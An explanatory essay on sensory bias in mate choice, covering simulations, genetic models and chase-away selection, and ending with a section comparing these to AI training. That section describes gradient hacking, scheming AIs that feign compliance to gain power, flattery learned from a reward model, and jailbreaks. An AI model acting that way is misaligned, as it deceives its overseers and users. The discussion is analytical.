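These studies show that selection on recognition can produce preferences that nobody selected for. Rebecca Fuller asked whether selection on feeding can also produce mate preferences that nobody selected for. She also asked whether the link between feeding and mate choice then limits how mate choice can evolve.

The two questions correspond to a weaker and a stronger version of the sensory bias hypothesis. *A reexamination of theoretical arguments that indirect selection on mate preference* explains that hardly anyone should dispute the weaker version, in which other kinds of selection shape the senses females use to choose mates. Some biologists go further and suggest that selection for another behaviour, such as avoiding predators, can stop mating behaviour from reaching its own optimum. Both versions require a genetic correlation between mating and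 the other behaviour, presumably from pleiotropy, but the stronger one also requires that selection on mating can't easily overcome this correlation.

Fuller (2009), in *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model*, simulated selection on populations of neural networks in two experiments. In the first, both feeding and mating preferences affected which networks reproduced. Fuller selected some populations to prefer food and mates of the same colour, such as red food and red mates, and others to prefer different colours, such as red food and blue mates. If a shared sensory system ties the preferences together, matching preferences should evolve more readily, because a mutation that strengthens the response to red would help with both tasks when food and mates are red, but would interfere with mating when the preferred mates are blue.

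Fuller found that the responses to selection on food and on mates were independent of each other. Networks could evolve to prefer red food and blue mates as readily as red food and red mates.

In the second experiment, Fuller selected only on feeding. Mating preferences had no effect on reproduction, so they were free to change in any direction. The networks became more attracted to mates of the same colour as the food, as sensory bias predicts, but the changes were small and inconsistent. Fuller's *Testing the assumptions of the sensory bias model* likewise reports that selecting for red food over yellow or blue food had small effects on mating preferences under some conditions and none under others.

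It may seem odd that feeding can shift mate preference when it doesn't hold it back. The standard equation for correlated responses shows how both can happen:

change in mate preference = *V* × (selection on mating) + *C* × (selection on feeding)

*V* is the amount of inherited variation in mate preference, and *C* is the covariance between the inherited parts of the feeding and mate preferences, which is larger when the two are more strongly correlated. Suppose *V* is 1, *C* is 0.1, and selection on feeding and selection on mate preference each have a strength of 1. Selection on feeding alone moves the preference for red mates by 0.1 a generation, which is slow but unopposed. When selection also favours red mates, the preference moves by 1.1 a generation. When selection favours blue mates instead, it moves by 0.9 towards blue. A change of ten units therefore takes about nine generations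 towards red and eleven towards blue, and random variation between runs could easily hide a difference that small.

If *C* were 0.9, the same change would take about five generations with matching colours and 100 with different ones. Fuller's first experiment should have revealed a constraint of that size. These numbers are only illustrative. In a real population, *C* can itself change as selection favours mutations that affect one preference more than the other.

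Many mutations in a network may change its feeding and mating responses to red separately. If feeding and mating share the units that detect red but use different connections from those units onward, selection can strengthen the connection from "red" to "eat" while weakening the one from "red" to "mate". This fits Rosenthal's distinction between detecting a stimulus and valuing it.

Fuller's simulations therefore support the weaker version of the hypothesis and count against the stronger one as a general rule. A small initial bias could still have lasting effects by giving the first red males an advantage over the first blue ones. Fisherian runaway could then strengthen the preference long after its link with food has stopped mattering. The second experiment could not test this because it included no males evolving to exploit the preference.

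Selection on feeding affected mating much more in German cockroaches than in the guppies that Cole and Endler bred, perhaps because of where the change occurs. The cockroach's aversion arises in taste neurons that serve both feeding and courtship. Further mutations might separate the two responses, but they have had only a few decades to arise and spread.

### What small networks leave out

Dawkins and Guilford (1995), in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, criticised the use of very simple networks to explain extravagant ornaments and symmetrical signals. However, Clemens, Schöneich and colleagues, in *A small, computationally flexible network produces the phenotypic diversity of song recognition*, argue that a small network can account for the variety of ways in which crickets recognise songs, which suggests that small size isn't necessarily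 the problem.

The way mutations work may matter more. Kamo's networks have 370 connections, and each can change separately. A gene in a fish may affect every light-sensitive cell of one type, so a single mutation changes how food, mates and predators all look to the fish. A model with a separate gene for every connection probably makes it too easy to change one response without changing the others. Fuller's experiments would be more informative about animals if someone repeated them with some genes that affect a single connection and others that affect a whole layer.

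Most of these models also fix the network's layout in advance. *An artificial life approach to studying niche differentiation in soundscape ecology* (2019) instead used NEAT, which lets evolution add units and connections as well as adjust weights. Each simulated species had a population of senders and a population of receivers, which had to decode a message and recognise whether it came from their own species. This design would suit a test of decoupling, because a network that could grow a separate pathway for mating might escape a bias that a fixed network could not.

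In another of Kamo's models, only the signal was inherited. Each generation of receivers started with new random weights and had to learn to recognise the current signal. More exaggerated signals evolved than when receivers inherited their weights, perhaps because receivers that start again every generation do not have time to lose the biases that long selection would remove.

The largest omission from these models is the harm that errors can cause. In Kamo's study, a network lost one point for accepting the wrong male, however often it happened and whatever else the female could have been doing. No simulated female went hungry because she mistook a male for food, or died because she stopped responding to a predator. The models are therefore much better evidence about modularity than about exploitability.

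### Deep networks as receivers

Deep networks, which have many layers of units, can work with photographs and video instead of simple patterns of a few black squares. *Efficient Coding and the Emergence of Sensory Biases*, by Hulse and Mendelson, describes a plan to use networks to study darters, small North American freshwater fish. They photographed males of four species and their habitats. For each habitat, they would train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent images using few active units, and then show it the males. If males have evolved to match the visual patterns of their surroundings, the network should need less activity to represent local males than males from elsewhere.

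The training does not involve mating, so any advantage for local males would be a by-product of learning to represent the habitat. But the experiment would measure how efficiently a network represents a male, not whether females prefer him. Linking the two would require tests on live fish.

Researchers can also search a deep network for the stimulus that produces the strongest response. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) did this with a model that predicts human brain activity from video. The search started with noise and repeatedly adjusted the image to increase the predicted response of a brain area that responds strongly to faces. The predicted response to the final image was roughly four times as strong as the one to a photograph of a face. Neither response was recorded from a person, so the stronger one may come from a quirk of the model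 that a brain doesn't share.

Kamo looked for supernormal stimuli by testing a few bird shapes chosen in advance. A search not limited to those shapes might have found a pattern that the networks accepted as readily as the correct male, even if it looked nothing like a bird.

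## How long a misdirected preference can last

In Fuller's simulated networks, the responses to food and to mates evolved independently, so a mate preference that began as a by-product of feeding could easily change. Real animals may take much longer to lose such a preference, even if it harms them. Biologists can estimate how long using quantitative genetics, the study of inherited variation in traits that many genes affect.

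### Two traits that change together

Rebecca Fuller, David Houle and Joseph Travis applied quantitative genetics to sensory bias in 2005. In their framework, the change in a set of traits over one generation equals the traits' genetic variances and covariances multiplied by the selection on each trait, plus the effect of new mutations. For a foraging trait *f*, such as attraction to orange food, and a mate preference *p*, such as attraction to orange males, this gives

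change in *f* = *V_f* × *s_f* + *C* × *s_p* + *m_f*

change in *p* = *V_p* × *s_p* + *C* × *s_f* + *m_p*

The second equation helped explain Fuller's networks. *V* and *C* again stand for inherited variation and covariance, *s* is the strength of selection on a trait, and *m* is the average effect of new mutations. The first equation adds the effect that selection on mate choice has on feeding.

Mutation matters most when selection is weak. Random changes to a complicated mechanism probably weaken it more often than they strengthen it, in which case an unused preference would slowly fade. Henshaw and colleagues assumed instead that mutations were equally likely to strengthen or weaken a preference, so the hidden preferences in their simulations wandered in both directions.

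Fuller, Houle and Travis note that sensory bias in its pure form assumes that mate choice has no consequences for fitness. This means *s_p* is zero in the equations, so only mutation and selection on feeding can change the preference. Frame and Servedio treat this as a matter of definition. They say that sensory bias evolves by natural selection on the senses, and that the term no longer fits a preference that sexual selection has reshaped.

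Pure sensory bias rests on the demanding assumption that a female's choice of mate has no effect on her survival or her offspring. Under that assumption, it can explain both how a preference arose and why it lasted. A preference that persists despite doing harm needs a further explanation.

### Why a genetic correlation is not enough

In *A reexamination of theoretical arguments that indirect selection on mate preference* (2022), James Fry examined the stronger, harmful version of the sensory bias hypothesis, in which selection on feeding keeps a mate preference away from its own optimum. A strong genetic correlation might seem enough to keep it there.

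Fry's objection follows from the second equation. Once the foraging trait reaches its optimum, selection no longer favours changing it, so *s_f* is zero. *C* × *s_f* is then also zero, however large *C* is, and nothing opposes selection on the preference. As the preference moves towards its optimum, it pulls the foraging trait away from its own, and selection brings the foraging trait back. The two traits can both stop changing only when each is at its optimum.

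The exception is a population with no inherited variation that would let one trait change without the other, as when the genetic correlation between the two traits is exactly 1 or −1.

To show that selection on feeding is constraining the evolution of mate choice, a researcher has to show that the two traits are genetically correlated and that selection is still pushing the foraging trait in one direction. Cole and Endler's selection experiment on guppies provides some evidence of a correlation, but it doesn't show whether wild guppies are still under selection to become more attracted to orange food.

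### A worked example

In an invented example, a new orange fruit appears in a stream, and the best value of the foraging trait *f* rises from 0 to 1. Orange males are no better than other males, so the best value of the preference *p* stays at 0. Both traits start at 0, with equal genetic variances and a genetic correlation of 0.8. Without the correlation, selection would close a tenth of the gap between each trait and its optimum every generation. The example leaves out mutation.

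In the first generation, *f* rises by 0.1. There is no selection on *p* yet, because it is already at its optimum, but it rises by 0.08 as a correlated response. From then on, selection pulls *p* back down while the continuing rise in *f* pushes it up. After *t* generations, the preference is

*p*(*t*) = 0.5 × (0.98^*t* − 0.82^*t*)

The numbers in brackets reflect how easily the two traits can change together and how easily they can separate. Most of the inherited variation affects both traits in the same direction, so the population closes 18 per cent of the gap in that direction each generation, leaving 0.82 of it. Little of the variation raises one trait while lowering the other, so only 2 per cent of the gap in that direction closes each generation, leaving 0.98.

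The preference peaks near 0.35 in generation 13, then falls to 0.18 by generation 50 and about 0.07 by generation 100. At generation 100, the foraging trait is still about 0.07 below its optimum, because selection against the preference has also held that trait back.

The outcome depends heavily on the correlation:

| Genetic correlation | Highest value of *p* | *p* in generation 100 | *p* in generation 1,000 |
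|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a correlation of 1, the two traits effectively evolve as one and settle halfway between their optima. Fry is right about the eventual outcome when the correlation is 0.99, but a biologist who sampled the population after 100 generations could easily mistake slow change for a permanent constraint.

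Even a thousand generations is short compared with the roughly 5 million years over which the swordtail genus has diversified. If a preference has lasted that long, its slow separation from the foraging trait is unlikely to be the reason unless the correlation between the two is extremely close to 1. More likely, the preference did little harm or had some use, or the foraging trait kept changing.

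The example can cover the first of these possibilities. With a correlation of 0.8 and no selection on *p*, the preference rises to 0.8 and stays there, which is the pure sensory bias of Fuller, Houle and Travis. If selection on *p* is a tenth as strong as on *f*, the preference peaks at about 0.67 and is still 0.55 in generation 100. Mildly harmful preferences can therefore last much longer than very harmful ones. A female water mite's occasional wasted grab at a male might be a mild harm of this kind.

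### A foraging target that keeps moving

Selection on feeding may never stop. Prey can keep becoming better camouflaged, for instance, so that a predator always does better with slightly sharper senses than its parents had. If the best value of *f* in the example keeps rising by 0.01 a generation, *f* trails it by about 0.28, and the preference stays near 0.22 for as long as the rise continues.

That may be an unusually fast rate. Fry used published measurements of living and fossil animals to calculate how quickly traits have changed, in standard deviations per generation. The highest average, for mammals that had colonised new places within the past 300 years, was 0.015. The average for mammals since the last ice age was 0.00015. If one unit in the example is a standard deviation, a target moving at the slower rate would hold the preference at only about 0.003.

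Selection on feeding may often be stronger than these figures suggest, because periods of opposing selection partly cancel out in a long-term average. For example, a fruit could be abundant in one decade and scarce in the next. But selection that keeps changing direction would push the preference down about as often as up, so it would not hold the preference steadily on one side of its optimum.

### One response or two?

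So a lot depends on how close the genetic correlation is to 1. In *Sexual Tension*, a review of a book by Göran Arnqvist and Locke Rowe, Jennions (2006) doubted that feeding constrains mate choice much. Jennions argued that if females like red fruit, only the slightest change in the nervous system should be needed to switch that liking off when they assess a male's plumage.

This is plausible for a bias that depends on how the brain values a colour, but less so for one that depends on a sense organ, like the German cockroach's taste for glucose. Even a change that is easy to describe may need a mutation that never appears. Cole and Endler selected guppies intensely for chasing blue and got no significant response. The goodeids that stopped biting yellow tail bands but are still attracted to them are better, though limited, support for Jennions's view.

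### When males evolve too

In the worked example, males never change, but once females respond less to an ornament, any male with a stronger version of it has an advantage.

In 1998, Brett Holland and William Rice proposed a repeating cycle they called chase-away sexual selection. *Chase-Away Sexual Selection in Crickets* explains that a male display first spreads because it exploits an existing bias and induces females to mate in a way that is worse for them. Females less attracted to the display then leave more offspring. This favours males with a more exaggerated display, which in turn favours even more resistant females.

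Fisherian runaway can also produce extravagant ornaments, but under chase-away selection the preference should be weaker in lineages that have had the ornament for a long time. Green swordtails prefer swords less strongly than *Priapella* do, which fits this prediction, but the comparison covers only two lineages.

Arnqvist argued in 2006 that two burdens on females could drive this kind of coevolution. Exploitation often harms females at first, because their response evolved for something else and they have no defence. Resistance often harms them too, because the response may still serve its original purpose. Arnqvist thought such conflict might be important but brief, and noted that biologists had very few measurements of either burden.

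Experiments have shown that males and females can evolve in response to each other. *Sexually antagonistic coevolution of the male nuptial gift and female feeding behaviour* describes populations of decorated crickets that evolved with an excess of either males or females. When females received food gifts from males of their own population, females from the male-biased populations fed for longer. When the researchers swapped the gifts between the two kinds of population, females from the female-biased populations fed for longer. Females therefore seem to feed for longer on gifts from males that evolved with more competition, as we would expect if those males had become better at manipulating them.

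Other studies have found resistance in females. Female fruit flies, for example, evolved to be less sensitive to harmful proteins in seminal fluid. This is good evidence that resistance can evolve, but it doesn't show that a female can easily resist a signal that resembles her food, because reacting less to a seminal protein presumably doesn't make it harder to find food.

### Raising the bar or losing interest

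The chase-away cycle depends on how females resist. Sergey Gavrilets and colleagues built a mathematical model of it in 2001 in which females could evolve only a higher threshold, meaning that they required a stronger signal before mating. The model produced arms races without end. Rowe, Cameron and Day (2005), in *Escalation, Retreat, and Female Indifference as Alternative Outcomes of Sexually Antagonistic Coevolution*, also let females become less sensitive to differences between males. In their model, the chance that a female mates when she meets a male is

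1 / (1 + exp(−*S*(*P* − *T*)))

*P* is the strength of the male's signal, *T* is the female's threshold and *S* is her sensitivity. She mates half the time when the signal equals her threshold. Suppose this rate is also best for her, and males have evolved a signal of 4 when her threshold is 2. The invented values below compare two ways she could resist.

| Female | Chance of mating, signal of 4 | Chance of mating, signal of 6 |
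|---|---|---|
| No resistance (*T* = 2, *S* = 1) | 88% | 98% |
| Higher threshold (*T* = 4, *S* = 1) | 50% | 88% |
| Lower sensitivity (*T* = 2, *S* = 0.1) | 55% | 60% |

Both kinds of resistance reduce females' response to current males. But with a higher threshold, a male still gains a lot by strengthening his signal from 4 to 6, which can start the next round of the arms race. With lower sensitivity, he gains little from a stronger signal, and if that signal also makes him easier for predators to find, males will evolve weaker signals again.

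Rowe and colleagues concluded that endless arms races should be much rarer than earlier models had implied. When natural selection on female sensitivity was weak, females in the model became nearly indifferent to the signal and lost very little fitness. When selection was strong, for instance because the same sensitivity helped females find food, they stayed responsive, males exploited them, and their fitness settled well below its maximum. The two simulations that illustrate this contrast differed only in the strength of natural selection on sensitivity, by a factor of a hundred.

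Females in this model end up permanently worse off, even though nothing is shifting the foraging optimum, because they use a single sensitivity both to find food and to respond to males. This is equivalent to a genetic correlation of exactly 1, which is Fry's exception, so the result only appears to contradict Fry. If females could evolve separate sensitivities for food and males, selection on feeding would no longer stop them from becoming indifferent to the signal.

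The model's assumptions also favor indifference, because a completely insensitive female mates half the time and most of the analysis treats this as the ideal rate. Rowe and colleagues also considered females that would mate too rarely without the signal. These females kept some sensitivity because the signal helped them, and males then exploited that sensitivity. Without natural selection against larger signals, the males' signals grew indefinitely while the females became nearly indifferent to them, and the females' fitness stayed close to its maximum. An extravagant ornament therefore doesn't imply that females strongly prefer it or that it is harming them.

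Rowe and colleagues suggest that when females become indifferent to a male trait that exploits them, another can spread in its place. If this keeps happening, females as a group may nearly always be responding to some signal that doesn't serve them well, even if each preference is short-lived.

Past conflict may also be hard to detect. When the model assumes weak natural selection on the senses, females end up mating at close to their best rate, so a biologist studying them at that point would find little harm. Jennions suggests experimentally reducing whatever seems to help females resist and measuring whether they then do worse. For the goodeids, this would mean finding a way to make females mistake tail bands for food again.

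### Selection through offspring

The equations treat selection on a preference as a single quantity, but part of it can be indirect, meaning that it acts through a female's offspring. As in Fisherian runaway, her young inherit genes for both the preference and the ornament, so the preference spreads if males with the ornament do well.

Frame and Servedio asked whether indirect selection could strengthen or weaken a preference that began as a sensory bias. In their basic model, blue males are easier for both females and predators to see than yellow males. Every female prefers blue males, and a rare gene variant changes the strength of that preference. The preference has no direct effect on a female's survival or fertility.

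The variant barely spread, rising in frequency by at most 0.0025 in 10,000 generations across the conditions tested. When all females share a preference, one male colour usually takes over, depending on whether females or predators have the stronger effect. Females with strong and weak preferences then mate with much the same males, so the variant does not become associated with a particular male colour.

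The exception was a model of two habitats with limited movement between them, in which blue males stood out in one and yellow males in the other. Both colours survived, and variants for a stronger preference spread, while those for a weaker one did not. So in these models, indirect selection either left the preference unchanged or strengthened it. Frame and Servedio expect that in nature, natural selection on the senses and the burden of searching for mates also matter.

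Indirect selection can be more powerful when an ornament reflects a male's quality. In 1997, Mark Kirkpatrick and Nick Barton estimated that it could change a preference by at most 3.5 per cent of a standard deviation per generation, and many biologists concluded that it was too weak to matter. Fry points out that evolution is rarely sustained at that speed. The estimate assumes perfect correlations between a female's preference and her mate's ornament, and between the ornament's genes and fitness. If both correlations were 0.3, the preference would change by about 0.3 per cent of a standard deviation per generation, which still adds up to a full standard deviation in about 320 generations.

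Such selection may strengthen a borrowed preference, because the best preference for choosing mates need not be zero. Grether describes a model by Yoh Iwasa and Andrew Pomiankowski in which females balance the benefit of a good mate against the burden of being choosy. If that burden rises with the square of the preference, the best preference is

*p* = *φt′* / 2*b*

Here *t′* is how closely the ornament reflects male quality, *φ* is how much a female and her young benefit from that quality, and *b* is how heavily choosiness burdens her. Doubling *t′* doubles the best preference. In the worked example, orange males were no better than others, so a preference of 0.35 was a mistake. If orange reflected health well enough to make 0.5 the best value, a female with a preference of 0.35 would not be choosy enough.

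Simulations by Henshaw and colleagues show another way for a preference to last. Ornaments often persisted for hundreds of thousands of generations. A preference carried no penalty in itself, but females that compared more males had fewer offspring. With the search penalty set at one ten-thousandth, a female that compared six males on average lost only 0.25 per cent of her fertility. With a penalty a hundred times larger, she lost 25 per cent.

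When females stop searching because it reduces their fitness too much, each mates with the one male she meets, whatever she prefers. The preference then has no effect on mating and can drift, though it might matter again if males became easier to compare. A biologist who observed only matings could wrongly conclude that the preference had disappeared, when females had just lost the opportunity to act on it. Henshaw and colleagues did not include continuing selection from feeding in their simulations, so we can't tell from them how long a useful foraging bias would keep a harmful preference in place.

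### The price of ignoring food

A female characin that ignored males' flags would probably miss some ants too. Similarly, Ryan writes in Nautilus that selection acts on an animal's bias towards orange in general, not just on a preference for orange males. Ryan compares this to male orchid bees that try to mate with flowers. Female bees are hard to find, so a male may do better by being too eager than by being so careful that he misses a real female.

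Suppose a male bee meets nine deceptive flowers for every female, and missing a female reduces his reproductive success 100 times as much as a wasted visit to a flower. A more careful male avoids all nine flowers but also misses one female in ten. For every ten encounters, he avoids nine wasted visits, but missing females harms him as much on average as ten wasted visits would, so the less careful male does slightly better. If the careful male missed only one female in twenty, the harm would equal that of five wasted visits, and he would do better than the less careful male.

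An animal can escape this trade-off by telling the two stimuli apart, as lesser wax moths do with male song and bat calls. A sensory trap lasts for long only if better discrimination is impossible or would make the animal miss too many meals.

Males can also affect how long the preference lasts. If females tell lures from prey by some small difference, males whose lures lack that difference will get more matings, which makes discrimination harder. But as lures become common, responding to them becomes more harmful, because a larger share of what looks like food is not food. A response that was worth keeping when one male in a hundred had the lure might therefore do females more harm than good when all males have it.

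Grether suggests testing theories of mate preference by changing what an ornament reveals about males and following the preference over many generations, which might be feasible in short-lived animals such as fruit flies. A similar experiment could test Ryan's argument. Researchers would start several populations from the same stock of a species whose males imitate food, then feed half of them prey that resembles the males' signal and the other half food that looks quite different. If females keep responding to the signal because ignoring it would make them miss meals, they should lose the response much sooner in the second group.

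## What the cases can and cannot say about AI training

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. In gradient descent, the standard method, a program works out which small change to each weight would improve the model's score on the training examples and makes all those changes at once. Training is outer selection with a known criterion, but the resulting model might respond to something else, as a guppy responds to orange. Several writers have used mate choice to argue about how likely such a mismatch is, though most of them were thinking of runaway selection, not sensory bias.

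### The peacock's tail and gradient hacking

Gradient hacking is a hypothetical process in which a model influences its training to preserve a goal of its own. For example, it might perform badly whenever an update would weaken the goal, so that training moves away from such updates. Ryan Kidd compared this with the evolution of the peacock's tail in *Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?* (2022).

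A peacock's large tail may at first have been a fairly reliable sign of vigour, or peahens may have come to prefer large tails by chance. Fisherian runaway then exaggerated both the tail and the preference. Males would now be more agile with shorter tails, but the first short-tailed male would lose matings, so selection does not shorten tails.

Kidd answers no to the title's question, because no agent in this process tries to protect the preference. Gradient descent also has no population of mates, and Kidd suspects that it gets stuck less easily than natural selection. But a search that makes small local improvements might still settle on a convenient proxy and exaggerate it, even if no agent defends the proxy.

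Runaway selection can happen if females follow a rule such as "take the longest tail available", because a son then gains by having a longer tail than his rivals, whatever the average is. A reader objected that it shouldn't happen at all. If peahens favour a tail length of 0.5, sons with tails of 0.5 do best with females, and since shorter tails help survival, females should come to favour slightly less than 0.5. This objection would be right if females preferred a fixed length. But female *Priapella* fish spent more time in courtship with males that had longer artificial swords, so existing biases can be at least partly open-ended, and runaway selection could then exaggerate them.

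Kidd advises AI developers to make outer selection stronger than any pressure from the proxy. With enough predators and little enough food, no peacock could sustain a huge tail. This works when the added pressure acts against the ornament itself. In Rowe, Cameron and Day's mating model, however, stronger natural selection on females' senses left females worse off, because they needed the same sensitivity to find food and so kept responding to males. If a useful response and a harmful one share a mechanism, stronger selection for the useful one may preserve both.

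*Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* makes the larger claim that sexual selection is itself something like an inner optimiser. Its target would be a gene's share of the species' descendants, regardless of how many descendants there are. The argument can be extended by comparing sexual selection to a game-playing program that improves by playing copies of itself, since each generation's matings produce the mates and rivals that the next generation will face. Winning such contests need not make a species better at surviving.

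The feedback between female preference and male ornament is real, but "inner optimiser" seems the wrong name for it. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimiser as a selected system that searches internally for good options. Sexual selection happens between animals, so it is better described as a second outer selection process, with female preferences as part of its criterion. We also learn little about sensory bias from this feedback. A female water mite clutches a trembling male because he triggers her hunting response, which requires no feedback between preference and ornament.

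Animals can also serve as examples of success. Genes cannot encode a response to every situation an animal will meet, so they build a brain that learns from a rough set of rewards. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures with two neural networks each. One chose actions and learned during the creature's life. The other had fixed, inherited weights and rated situations as good or bad, and the first network learned from those ratings. A creature whose inherited network rated situations badly could learn to run towards predators, and selection would then remove it.

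Mate choice gives a reason for caution about copying animals' many separate rewards for food, safety and mates, as some people think AI developers should. Separate rewards offer less protection when they depend on the same sense organ. In German cockroaches, a change in taste that protected females from bait also disrupted courtship. Evolution also involved an enormous number of failures, and the animals we can study descend from those whose preferences worked well enough.

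### Ice cream, sucralose and unpredictable tastes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, summarise the book's analogy with evolution to attack it. It would have been hard to predict that people would evolve to enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would evolve huge tails, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it will be just as hard to predict what a trained AI will want.

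Their other example is sucralose, an artificial sweetener. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* describes the worry that an AI with more power than it had in training might best satisfy its preferences with something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

The peacock's tail is a standard example of runaway selection, whereas sucralose is much closer to sensory exploitation. Sucralose triggers a taste that helped our ancestors find energy, but it provides almost none. Similarly, a female characin that bites an ant-shaped flag is responding to a food cue without getting food, though a person drinking diet cola usually knows that it has almost no energy.

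Experiments on sensory bias only partly support the claim that such preferences are unpredictable. No one could have predicted that females would like a chuck just from knowing that selection favours frogs with more surviving offspring. But Ryan and Rand could measure how a frog's ear was tuned and test a related species whose males don't chuck. Phelps and Ryan could even predict females' responses to new calls, using artificial networks with roughly the right evolutionary history. Testing may likewise reveal more about an AI model than knowing what it was trained to do. If so, developers can infer little from a good score on the training task about how a model will respond to unfamiliar inputs, and would learn more by testing it on them.

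### Genomes, brains and weights

Barnett and colleagues' main objection is that natural selection acts only on the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that the animal learns. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every connection in the network that produces the behaviour. They see evolution as more like tuning a program that then trains its own network, so they expect its results to be hard to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares already knew of the objection. Their online *Resources for Chapter 4* lists the difference between gradient descent and natural selection among the questions their chapter covers.

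Barnett and colleagues think a child's upbringing is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is. They predict that someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K. replies in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that this kind of prediction fails for extramarital sex.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, had already estimated how much faster brains learn than genes evolve. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many domains and the methods for aligning it stop working. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. In most animals, all that learning is lost when the individual dies. Human culture preserves some of it, and even if only one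 part in 10,000 survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. Developers don't train AI by running billions of learning steps and then deleting the result, so Pope sees no reason to expect a sudden jump like the one culture gave humans.

Pope makes a similar argument about values in *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. A prehistoric forager and a modern ice cream lover are more like two training runs of the same program than one trained system in two environments, because each brain learned from scratch in its own surroundings. Pope also argues that people come to seek out ice cream because eating it is rewarding. Without the reward, eating it would not make them more inclined to seek it.

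This objection applies to some borrowed preferences much better than to others. Characin sisters raised on different food prefer different flags, just as two training runs on different data might produce different models. The objection also applies to guppies that learned to expect food near orange paper. But guppies raised on pale brown food still pecked at orange discs more than at any others, though they had never gained anything from orange. And nothing suggests that a water mite has to learn to clutch at vibrations. In both cases, a response that the animal's own experience didn't create has a new effect in a new situation. These animals are therefore better examples than ice cream of what worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

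Unlike AI models, though, even these animals develop from genomes. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls evolution a loose analogy and says it would be closer to machine learning if selection acted directly on whole brains. Kamo and Fuller did roughly that on a tiny scale by changing the connection weights of artificial networks directly and selecting among the networks. In Fuller's networks, selection on feeding shifted mate preference only slightly and did not stop it from evolving separately.

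Barnett and colleagues therefore seem right that control over individual weights makes an unwanted response easier to correct, at least if the training criterion penalises it. Such responses can still arise where the criterion doesn't measure them. Gradient descent may also produce larger or smaller by-products than random mutation does, but we can't determine this from Fuller's simulations.

It seems to matter whether selection acts before or after learning. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* describes networks whose starting weights evolved under selection for performance after learning. These networks learned very differently from those trained by gradient descent or a genetic algorithm alone.

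Carlsmith uses the analogy to ask about more sophisticated goals. If human technology stood still while evolution went on selecting people for vastly longer, the people who came to dominate might value spreading their genes for its own sake. They might instead value something closely correlated with it, such as having as many children as possible. Or they might spread their genes to gain power for some other long-term goal. Carlsmith compares this last case to a scheming AI, which plays along with training in order to get power later.

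Mate choice can only illustrate preferences for something correlated with reproductive success. A guppy presumably has no concept of reproductive success, so she can't value it or pretend to value it. Finding more sensory traps therefore won't show how likely an AI is to scheme.

### Fitness and what developers want

Some critics object that natural selection has no goal for an animal's preferences to depart from, so a guppy that prefers orange hasn't failed at an assigned task. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) argues that under each of four major definitions, fitness measures the intensity of selection. This is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

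For animals, this objection changes the wording more than the substance, because a preference can still persist while reducing the number of offspring its bearer leaves. The objection matters more for AI, where two things can go wrong. A developer who wants helpful answers may reward answers that users merely like, a mistake with no counterpart in natural selection, where nobody intends anything. Separately, the model may learn to pursue something other than what the developer rewarded.

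S.K.'s main example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users. S.K. presents it as evidence that AI models learn easy proxies, and notes that flattery earned likes. But if training rewarded flattery, the model may have learned exactly what it was taught. The problem would then be a badly chosen criterion, and the guppies and mites would have no bearing on it.

### Should anyone use the analogy?

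Pope would drop the comparison with evolution altogether. In his parable, a car company's vehicles sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and other carmakers can learn essentially nothing from this about building safe cars. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that such a strict standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. A rejoinder to Mowshowitz repeated that two situations can look alike and have entirely different causes.

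They disagree partly because they describe the causes at different levels. Although a genome and a gradient have little in common, any system selected to respond well to one range of inputs will respond somehow to inputs outside that range. Researchers have shown this in frogs and in small artificial networks, and there is no obvious reason large networks would be exempt. This is a good reason to look for by-product objectives in AI models, but we can't learn from the animals how common or harmful such objectives will be.

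### Who would exploit an AI's biases?

Ornaments evolve in populations of competing males. Gradient descent usually trains one model at a time, so it may seem that nothing could ever exploit a model's biases.

Exploitation can happen without a population, though, if some process varies a signal and keeps the versions that get a stronger response. Developers often set up such a process deliberately. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In biological terms, the reward model is the receiver and the chatbot is the signaller.

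Suppose a reward model gives one point for each useful fact and, because the better answers it learned from happened to be polite, half a point for each compliment. Ordinary answers rarely contain more than one compliment, so their scores are a reasonable guide to quality. But an answer with two facts and ten compliments scores 7, while one with three facts and one compliment scores 3.5. A chatbot trained on these scores could end up praising its users excessively, though no one planned it. Like the chuck in a frog's call, the compliments are easy to add and happen to get a stronger response.

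Unlike female goodeids, which can evolve resistance, a reward model can't become resistant during such training unless developers update it. But they can also stop the training early, collect new comparisons or replace the reward model.

Exploiters can also appear after training. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect that superintelligent AIs will operate in environments that select inputs to mislead them. They therefore regard strange behaviour in response to jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) as weak evidence about such AIs. Mate choice suggests that they dismiss this evidence too quickly. Signals that trigger a response tend to spread when the response benefits someone else, and a widely used model receives input from many people who would gain from particular answers.

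A model can also misbehave when nobody is trying to exploit it. S.K. gives the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, playing the part of "MechaHitler". The prompt apparently responsible came from a company employee who wanted to steer the model away from left-wing views.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on AI models can test how closely their responses are linked. The comparisons with animals that follow are inferences that the AI researchers did not draw.

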